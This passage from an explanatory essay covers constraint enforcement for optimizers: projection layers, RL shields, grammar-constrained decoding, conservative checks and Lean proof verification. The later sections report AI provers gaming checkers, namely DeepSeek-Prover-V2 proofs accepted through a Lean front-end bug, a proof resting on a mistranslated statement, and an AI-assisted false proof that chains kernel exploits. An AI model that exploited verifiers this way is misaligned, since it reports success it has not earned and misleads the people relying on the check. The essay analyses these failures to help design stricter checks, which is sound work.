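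In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) built a more general layer, whose output is the solution of a small optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Training requires knowing how the solution changes with the layer's inputs. The solver's last calculation provides this with little extra computation, but solving the problem is computationally demanding. *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021) describes OptNet as practical below about 100 variables and possibly intractable above that.

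*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) splits a convex constraint into two parts that are each easy to project onto, such as a set of equations and a set of simple bounds, and alternates between them. After a finite number of steps, the output satisfies the equations but may still violate the bounds slightly.

Projection can also reduce the gradient to zero, which stops training. Suppose an output may be at most 1, the best value is 0.5, and the network's raw output is 3. The projected output is 1 and stays 1 if the raw output falls to 2.9, so the gradient is zero and training never reaches 0.5. Computing the loss on the raw output as well avoids this.

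DC3, by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), satisfies equations by solving for some of the variables, and reduces violations of inequalities by gradient descent. Suppose x + y must equal 10 and y must be at least 4. The network predicts only x, say 8, and the completion step computes y = 2. The correction step then adjusts x by gradient descent on the squared violation, (4 − y)², and recomputes y each time. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining violation, so ten steps reduce it from 2 to 0.21. The sum is exactly 10 throughout, but y ends at about 3.79, which is still below 4.

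Completion requires variables that the equations can always determine. Min and Azizan show that such variables may not exist, using the counterexample x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1, where x is the network's input. The equation fixes y₂ at x = 0 and y₁ at x = 1, so neither is free for every input.

### Feasibility, quality and speed

*Convex-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and Hou, 2026) compared several of these layers on problems with 100 variables, 50 equations, 50 linear inequalities and a non-convex objective. The paper's own method replaces curved constraints with flat approximations and corrects the worst violations in blocks. SnareNet takes damped steps toward the feasible set, and JAXopt solves the projection as a quadratic program, much as OptNet would. The gap is the average percentage by which the objective is worse than that of a reference solution. An output counts as feasible if it violates no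 constraint by more than 0.001.

| Method | Gap | Feasible | Largest violation | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | 7.89% | 99.8% | 0.309 | 3.0 ms |
| SnareNet | 6.17% | 100% | 0.00090 | 3.0 ms |
| JAXopt | 0.39% | 100% | 0.0009999 | 7.2 ms |
| Πnet, 50 steps | 0.33% | 100% | 0.00010 | 0.6 ms |
| Convex-SKM-Net | 0.19% | 100% | 0.0009995 | 0.5 ms |

In a second test with 100 quadratic inequalities, every method kept all its outputs within 0.0001 of feasibility, but DC3's gap was 67 percent, compared with 0.012 percent for Convex-SKM-Net. Nearly feasible outputs can therefore differ greatly in quality. When Zhu and colleagues attached Convex-SKM-Net, Πnet or SnareNet to an already trained network, the gap was about 3.9 percent for all three. Training the network with the layer in place reduced the gap to between 0.01 and 0.16 percent, because the network could learn which raw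 outputs led to good corrected ones.

Whether a layer saves time depends on how fast a conventional solver is on the same problem. On non-convex problems with 1,000 variables, Grontas and colleagues found that a conventional solver took about 10 seconds per problem, while Πnet took 6 milliseconds. But on a convex drone-control problem, Zhu and colleagues found that the commercial solver MOSEK took 5 milliseconds on one processor thread to reach an essentially exact answer. Πnet took 76 milliseconds on a GPU to bring every output within tolerance, and Convex-SKM-Net took 0.9 milliseconds.

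An earlier experiment by Min and Azizan shows how much violating the constraints improved the objective. The best feasible objective averaged −14.28, where lower is better. A network trained without constraints reached −27.43 by violating all 50 equations. HardNet reached −14.10 and DC3 reached −12.57, both with no violation at the reported precision.

Guarantees are weaker for non-convex constraints. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly applies a damped version of HardNet's formula to linear approximations of the constraints. It proves that the violation shrinks toward zero under conditions that include the violation always having a slope leading down to the feasible set. In a test with a wheeled robot and an obstacle, the method's objective averaged 1.4 percent worse than the solver's, compared with 13.6 percent for DC3. But after 500 steps the equations of motion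 were still off by up to 0.058, while DC3's completion step satisfied them exactly.

In *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, Chzhen and Donti (2026) train a second network to do the projecting. For a feasible region made of two separate crescents, the basic version gave feasible outputs 84 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the objective. A version with two decoding networks did so every time, in about half a millisecond. Because the network learns the region from examples, it doesn't guarantee feasible outputs for new cases. In a simulated navigation task, it had 24 violations per episode and a reward of −1.1, compared with 54 violations and a reward of 2.2 for PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier.

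### Does the slack come back?

An iterative projection must stop after a finite number of steps, and the table counts an output as feasible if its violations are within 0.001. JAXopt and Convex-SKM-Net stop once they are within tolerance, which is why their largest violations are just below it. Stopping earlier can reduce the gap but leave outputs infeasible. When Zhu and colleagues stopped Πnet after 5 steps, the gap was 0.025 percent, but no output was feasible and some violations reached 1.7. After 40 steps, every output was feasible and the gap was 0.331 percent. On the drone problem, SnareNet's original stopping rule gave a gap of 0.02 percent, with 78 percent of outputs feasible. A stricter rule made all outputs feasible and raised the gap to 2.9 percent.

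The usual reply is that extra steps take little time, and the evidence for Πnet supports this. Going from 50 to 100 steps took another 0.4 milliseconds, reduced the largest violation from 0.0001 to 0.00000002 and left the gap unchanged to five decimal places. The slack remaining after 50 steps therefore had almost no effect on the objective. For their own method, Zhu and colleagues prove that the distance to the feasible set shrinks by at least a constant factor per round if the constraints are convex, their slopes are bounded and some point satisfies them all with some margin.

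For simple feasible sets, an exact final step can remove any remaining constraint violation. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) applies such a step to competing methods in a portfolio problem, where the shares must sum to 1 and stay below a cap. A designer can also tighten the limits in advance, as in the circle packings of Berthold and colleagues. Neither approach helps much when the constraints are non-convex and the iteration gets stuck away from the feasible set.

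### Masks and shields

When an agent chooses from a list of actions, a mask can remove the forbidden ones by setting their scores to minus infinity before softmax, which gives them zero probability. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the first action is forbidden, the other two get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a theoretical justification for training this way. The resulting gradients are unbiased, so the mask doesn't distort learning.

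Masking invalid actions can even improve learning. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) explains that an agent trained without a mask learns to avoid an action in states where it is invalid, and that this avoidance carries over to states the agent hasn't visited. An agent that finds "open door" useless in ten rooms without doors may hardly ever try it in an eleventh room that has one.

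The rules of a board game determine the mask, but a robot needs a program, called a shield, that predicts which actions are dangerous and blocks or replaces them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that uses a model of the environment to compute the risk of every action in every state, then masks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold such as 0.01. If an action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterward, the threshold doesn't limit the total risk over a series of actions. An agent that takes a new 1 percent risk at each of 100 decisions has a 63 percent chance of an accident.

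The guarantee also depends on how well the model matches reality. Wan and colleagues point out that formal checks for robots in general hold only if the safety criteria, the estimate of the robot's state and the assumed physics all fit the task.

Computing a shield can be slow. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a two-player version of Snake, in which a program calculates the risk of collision before each turn. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. A strict shield can also lower performance. An agent whose shield blocked almost any risk in training did slightly worse than one with a permissive shield, because it had to leave some apples to its opponent.

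### Relying on the shield

An agent that never experiences a collision has little reason to learn to avoid one. In the Snake experiments, the researchers trained agents with and without a shield, and penalized two of them during training whenever the shield blocked an action. Each agent then played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
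|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield and penalty | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive shield and penalty | 925 | 741 |

When the shield was removed, the agent trained without one won 43 fewer games, and the agent trained with one won 208 fewer. The reward in this version of the game encouraged risky attacks, and all three agents trained with a shield learned to rely on cutting off the other snake instead of collecting apples. The penalty for blocked actions narrowed the difference in unshielded wins by less than half.

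The simplest answer is to leave the shield on, since all four agents won about equally often with it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) gives another reason. Its unshielded policy was perfectly safe in the original environment, but its probability of staying safe fell to almost zero after the environment changed. The shielded policy stayed safe every time but earned less reward. Learned caution may therefore fail even in an agent that never had a shield to rely on.

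For agents that must eventually act without a shield, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls gradually during training, so that the agent experiences the consequences of unsafe actions. This suits cases where violations are unfortunate but not dangerous, because the agent has to commit some to learn.

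### Valid form, wrong content

Grammar-constrained decoding applies a mask to a language model's choices. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each choice a program removes the tokens that could not lead to a valid output. The technique is usually applied to JSON, a text format for structured data, with a schema that lists the required fields and their types. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that enforcing JSON's general grammar improved results on a set of 99 tasks, and enforcing each task's own schema improved them significantly more.

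The guarantee depends on the model finishing its output and the program interpreting the schema correctly. Such programs differ in the schema features they support, which *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) measures, among other things.

Masking one token at a time can also distort the model's output distribution. Suppose the only valid answers are A1 and B2. Without the mask, the model starts with A 90 percent of the time but then almost always generates 2, giving the invalid A2. The probability is 0.009 for A1 and 0.1 for B2, so B2 is about 11 times as likely as A1. With the mask, the model still starts with A 90 percent of the time but must then generate 1, so 90 percent of its answers are A1.

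A more basic objection is that a schema constrains only the form. If it asks for a name and an age, "N/A" and 0 are valid entries. In the benchmark that supplied the 99 tasks, one reference answer merely copied the schema, which is valid JSON but useless, and the researchers excluded that task. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), each of 21 models passed the JSON check more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. In a smaller test on 115 audio tasks, having the provider enforce the schema made little difference to the accuracy of the values.

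| Model | JSON pass rate, before and after | Correct values, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 95.6% | 23.7%, 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3%, 86.9% | 19.0%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9%, 80.8% | 18.0%, 17.3% |

Correct enforcement should bring the pass rate for finished outputs to 100 percent. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell, which suggests that some outputs were truncated or that the provider enforced something different from what the benchmark checked.

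Defenders of constrained decoding can reply that it was never meant to ensure correct content, and that a valid form at least lets other software read the output. A better schema can also prevent some placeholders. If a document doesn't mention a person's age but the schema requires a number, every valid output contains a made-up one. Allowing an empty value lets the model leave the age blank. A schema can also limit a field to names that occur in the document, though it can't ensure that the model picks the right one.

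*STAGE* (2026) reports that a grammar improved the structure of a small model's outputs but not their values, while training on examples raised the share of correct values by 22 percentage points. Adding the grammar to the trained model then lowered schema validity by four points and the share of correct values by two. A grammar that matched the schema exactly would never remove a token that a valid output needs, so here too the program was probably either enforcing a slightly different rule or cutting some outputs short.

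## Checks that can err only by rejecting

When the form of a solution can't rule out violations, a conservative check on each finished solution still can. Such a check may reject valid solutions, but it never accepts an invalid one.

### Why stronger search cannot break a conservative check

The argument has three premises: the check accepts only solutions that satisfy the constraint as written, no solution counts until the check accepts it, and the optimizer can't alter the check. If all three hold, no accepted solution breaks the written constraint, however long or cleverly the optimizer searches. For the result to be what the designer wanted, the written constraint must also exclude everything the designer meant to exclude.

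A conservative check never accepts an invalid candidate, so it stays reliable however strong the search is. With other checks, a longer search is more likely to find a candidate that they wrongly accept.

The direction of the error therefore matters more than its size. Suppose x must not exceed 1 and the objective rises with x. If the gauge reads 0.001 too low, the optimizer ends up at 1.001, over the limit. If it reads 0.05 too high, the optimizer stops at 0.95, which loses some performance but respects the limit, even though the error is 50 times larger. An excess of 0.001 may be harmless, but small errors on the permissive side are not always so. Any positive tolerance, however small, let the tensor T pass as a sum of two terms instead of three.

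Average accuracy does not distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates are valid. One checker accepts every valid candidate and a single invalid one, so it is 99.99 percent accurate. Another rejects all the invalid candidates and a random 2,000 of the valid ones, so it is 80 percent accurate. If the single invalid candidate outscores everything else, a search that keeps the best score always returns it under the first checker. Under the second, the search always returns a valid solution, and there is a 99.99 percent chance that at least one of the ten best valid candidates is still available. A verifier that scores too low on average does not give the same protection, because it can still overrate the particular answers that an optimizer picks.

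The Lean Kernel Arena tests programs that check mathematical proofs. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that this experimental checker rejected all 49 faulty test proofs and accepted 100 of 102 correct ones. A checker that accepted all the correct proofs and two faulty ones would have the same overall accuracy, 98.7 percent, but would be useless against an optimizer that found either error. *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes another program on the site, which gives no verdict on anything outside the part of Lean it supports.

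### Choosing a margin

The simplest way to make a check conservative is to require some room to spare. Let ĝ(x) be the program's estimate of g(x), which is positive when x breaks the constraint, and suppose the two never differ by more than E. The check accepts x only if

ĝ(x) ≤ −E

Then g(x) ≤ ĝ(x) + E ≤ 0, so x is feasible. The grid margin Lh/2 works this way.

For convex problems, the score lost to the margin has a simple upper limit. The check accepts every solution with g(x) ≤ −2E, because the estimate is then at most −E. Suppose some solution has g(x) ≤ −m and scores D less than the best one. Moving a fraction 2E/m of the way from the best solution toward it gives a solution with g(x) ≤ −2E that scores at most 2ED/m less than the best. If m is 0.1, D is 5 points and E is 0.000001, the margin lowers the score by at most 0.0001 points.

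Margins don't work for exact equations, because no solution satisfies an equation with slack, so the check would reject everything. Sometimes a program can instead prove that an exact solution lies nearby. For example, 1.414² is below 2 and 1.415² is above it. Squaring is continuous, so x² = 2 has an exact solution between 1.414 and 1.415.

E has to cover every candidate the optimizer can submit, and the safest way to set it is to derive it mathematically. For example, when a program adds n numbers in double precision, the error is at most about n × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the sum of their absolute values. For a million numbers whose absolute values sum to 1,000, that is about 0.0000001. The actual error is usually much smaller because rounding errors partly cancel, but the bound also holds for inputs chosen to prevent this.

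Engineers who can't derive a bound often measure errors on sample cases. Wan and colleagues describe one way to do this in robot monitoring, called conformal prediction, which runs a predictor on cases with known outcomes, records the errors, and uses a quantile of them as the margin for later predictions. With 99 known cases, the error on one new case of the same kind has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error.

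That guarantee weakens when an optimizer chooses the candidates. Among 1,000 new candidates, about 50 may have errors larger than the margin, and the search favors those whose errors make them look better. Setting the margin to the largest of 1,000 measured errors is only a partial fix, because a million further draws would include about 1,000 larger errors.

The search also moves away from the kind of cases in the sample. In the physics simulator with steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow swing gained 1 percent of its energy per second, while a faster one gained nearly 5,000 times as much. A safety factor such as the 1.25 in NVIDIA's kernel benchmark allows for errors slightly larger than the measured ones, but is far too small to cover such an increase. Wan and colleagues therefore distinguish a verifier's agreement with a fixed reference from its behavior when somebody searches for inputs that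 it scores wrongly. Measuring errors on candidates an optimizer has found gives a better estimate of E, though still only an estimate.

### Intervals, fractions and proofs

Interval arithmetic calculates the margin during the computation. It replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, and after every operation it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up.

A packing of the two circles in opposite corners of a square, with radii that sum to s, is valid if √2 × (1 − s) is at least s. Suppose the program represents √2 only by the lower bound 1.414 and the upper bound 1.415, and rounds to five decimals.

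| Sum of radii s | Range for √2 × (1 − s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5857 | 0.58582 to 0.58624 | Valid |
| 0.58575 | 0.58574 to 0.58617 | Undecided |
| 0.5858 | 0.58567 to 0.58610 | Undecided |
| 0.59 | 0.57974 to 0.58015 | Invalid |

A conservative check rejects both undecided packings, although the one with 0.58575 is valid. Tightening the bounds on √2 to 1.41421 and 1.41422 lets the check decide both correctly.

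An interval can also stand for a whole range of inputs, so it covers the gaps between the test points in a grid. For x between 0 and 1, the rule for products puts x(1 − x) between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.25, and the upper bound is loose because the calculation treats x and 1 − x as if they varied independently. Splitting the range into 10 pieces lowers the upper bound to 0.3, and splitting it into 100 lowers it to 0.255. As with grids, the number of pieces needed grows quickly with the number of variables.

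Agarwal used interval arithmetic to prove an upper bound of 2.7169 on the sum of the radii of 26 circles. The proof relies on a finite list of inequalities involving π and tangents. A program accepts an inequality only if the whole interval computed for the difference between its two sides is positive. In one of the main inequalities, the difference is more than 0.000028 in every case except three, where the two sides are exactly equal. Equality cannot be proved with an interval of nonzero width, so Agarwal proved those three cases by algebra.

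Exact fractions leave no undecided cases, so the certificate for the packing itself uses them. But they can't represent √2 or π, and their digits can multiply quickly during a calculation. Squaring a 50-digit fraction ten times gives one with about 51,200 digits.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, can handle statements about infinitely many cases. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Other parts of Lean help fill in the steps, and their mistakes do no harm as long as the kernel checks what they produce. The kernel again errs on the safe side, by rejecting true statements that come without a proof.

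### Lenient search, strict acceptance

A yes-or-no check provides no gradient for a search to follow, so a two-stage scheme searches with a smooth, lenient score and then applies the strict check.

The starting program in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* places the circles at random and then reduces a penalty on constraint violations. Next, it fixes the centers and calculates the best radii, which is an easy linear problem because the non-overlap rule becomes a limit on rᵢ + rⱼ for each pair. A separate checker then tests the result with zero tolerance. The language model's rewritten solvers are scored on the sum of radii that the checker confirms, so a solver that only exploits the penalty gains nothing.

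The strict check should come early enough to affect which candidates survive. If a search keeps only the ten best by the lenient score, all ten may rank that high only because they violate constraints, and a strict check at the end would then reject them all. Repairing candidates before comparing them avoids this.

The checker should also share no code with the solver. If both call the same faulty distance function, the solver can produce overlapping circles that the checker accepts.

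The scheme is less suitable for reinforcement learning, because the lenient score changes the model. A model rewarded for exploiting a weak check learns to exploit it more, and a strict check at the end can only reject its answers. If training can find the exploit, the strict check should be part of the reward.

### Bugs in the checker

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model that writes proofs in Lean. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reported that at least three of its published proofs were bad. They used a command that looks for a suitable theorem and leaves a placeholder for the missing step if it finds none. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but the command, combined with a certain change of type, triggered a bug in the front end, the part of Lean that processes a proof before the kernel checks it. As a result, Lean gave no warning, didn't store the theorem, and never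 sent the proof to the kernel.

The kernel had made no mistake, but DeepSeek had apparently relied on Lean's front end to report whether a proof was correct, so solutions counted that the kernel, the conservative check, had never accepted. One of the three proofs was for the miniF2F benchmark, and Rute expected the correction to lower that score by less than a percentage point. The trick was common in the smaller version of the model. A participant in the same discussion called this standard behavior for models trained by reinforcement learning and advised laboratories to use the safest available proof checking in training, even if it slows them down.

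*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, now describes a series of increasingly strict checks. It groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones, which need the most protection. The last column follows Rute's account, except for the comparator entry, which follows from how the tool works.

| Check | What it does | Catches the 2025 proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build | Reports errors and placeholders | No |
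| Listing axioms | Shows every assumption behind a theorem | Yes, because the theorem is missing |
| lean4checker | Runs stored proofs through the kernel again | Not by itself |
| comparator | Builds the proof in isolation, rechecks it, and compares the theorem with a trusted statement | Yes, because the theorem is missing |

In 2026, researchers found bugs in the kernel itself. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin, with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that could make the kernel accept any theorem. It didn't affect comparator. Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. The disproof exploited another kernel bug, which worked even through comparator. According to *Postmortem for Lean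 kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report.

Comparator can also run nanoda, a separately written checker that did not have the same bug. The false proof passed nanoda too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. Kumar had combined the kernel exploit with an unrelated one for nanoda, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). If two checkers each accept one faulty proof in 1,000 by accident, and their faults are independent, both will accept only one in a million. But a deliberate search can get a faulty proof past both by combining an exploit for each. A second checker still makes the attack harder, and Lean's developers (2026) point out that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone.

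Faults also still occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's marks of approval beside it. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts up text, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

So the first premise is true of the kernel's design but only mostly true of the software. A bug is still easier to deal with than a tolerance, because fixing a bug removes false proofs without rejecting valid ones, whereas lowering a tolerance usually rejects some good solutions. Anyone can also run an old proof through the corrected checker. Rechecking is enough for a mathematical library, but it comes too late if someone has already paid out prize money or installed a program because the proof was accepted.

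### Proofs of less than the designer meant

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs that the company's language model Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem. The proofs cover 239 entry points, small programs that feed test data to a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs establish that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. No amount of testing could establish this, because there are more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs of 64 million bytes alone.

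The guarantee's limits are all in the statements themselves. It doesn't cover a 100-megabyte file, functions that the entry points never call, or hardware and an operating system that behave differently from the modeled RISC-V processor and Linux system. It also doesn't ensure that the output is correct, since a decompression program that always returned an empty file would never crash. The size limit is the easiest to deal with, because a program that uses such a library can refuse larger files, and the proof then covers every file it accepts.

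Gaps of this kind contain real bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs and found two faults. One could make the program unavailable, and the specification had not ruled it out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

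A statement can even be so weak that it rules nothing out. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) studies language models that write programs together with proofs, and separates three questions: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proved condition refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification captures the requirement. It proposes an automatic test for the second question, which checks whether the condition refers to something defined in the specification. If the specification defines a property P that is true of every number, a program with a proof of P passes the test. Someone who knows the requirement must still judge whether P captures it.

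Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect, because anything follows from them. A theorem that begins "if x is above 2 and below 1" is provable whatever it concludes. *ProofGate*, an audit of AI-written Lean proofs, therefore tests separately for dishonest proofs, statements that don't match the original problem, and assumptions that can't all be true.

### The cost of rejecting good solutions

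A strict check can leave a model with almost nothing to learn from. If a model proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts and training compares eight attempts at a time, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success. Partial credit for proofs that look promising would help, but it would also reward features that make a proof look promising without bringing it closer to being correct.

Dividing a task into parts can make success more likely while keeping the check strict. Suppose a proof consists of five lemmas, each of which the model can prove one time in ten. If the chances are independent, an attempt to prove all five succeeds once in 100,000 times. If the model works on one lemma at a time, eight attempts include at least one valid proof of that lemma 57 percent of the time. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 divides the work similarly, with one model sketching the proof and a smaller one filling in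 the parts. This approach requires a task whose parts can be checked separately, which is common in mathematics but much less so in writing or medical advice.

A tolerance is often the better choice when a small violation does no harm. A delivery plan that exceeds a van's weight limit by a gram is fine, so proving that a plan has no such excess would waste effort.

### Does the pressure move elsewhere?

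A common objection is that an optimizer blocked in one place will exploit whatever remains unchecked. There is some support for this in Zhu's account of how DeepSeek-Prover-V2 handled a miniF2F problem with a mistake in its Lean translation (Rute and Zhu 2025). The model derived a contradiction from the mistake and so "proved" the theorem. Zhu suspected that reinforcement learning had taught it to recognize such errors.

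The case shows that a model can exploit a bad statement, but not that stricter checking caused it to. The same model was exploiting the front-end bug at the time, so both exploits were still available. A prover that tries many approaches might also find a contradiction by chance, without having learned to look for one. The three questions in *Verified but Vacuous* don't settle whether stricter checking was the cause either, because each applies only to programs that passed the one before. The results show which faults remain, but not whether removing one kind made another more common.

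Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models. The argument is sound, although their firm, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work. But the argument is about where people need to spend their time, and it would hold even if no optimizer ever exploited anything.

Better evidence would come from comparing violations of one rule before and after the check on another rule is made stricter. The closest example is the length correction in preference training, which did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. The correction was a penalty on one feature of a learned score, so it is only indirect evidence about strict checks.

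A strict check on one rule should displace violations to another only if the violations compete for a shared budget. Suppose an optimizer can break rule A by an amount a and rule B by an amount b, and its score rises by a + b. If each violation has its own limit of 1, the optimizer sets a = b = 1, and a strict check that forces a to 0 leaves b at 1. If the two instead share a budget, such as a² + b² ≤ 2, the optimizer still starts at a = b = 1, but the same check raises b to about 1.41.

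In the second case, the total violation falls from 2 to 1.41, so the strict check helps if both kinds of violation are equally harmful. But if violations of B do three times as much harm per unit as violations of A, total harm rises from 4 to 4.24. The guarantee for A still holds, because it doesn't cover B. A designer who expects this should measure b before and after tightening the check on A. If only one of the two constraints can have a strict check, the designer should choose B.
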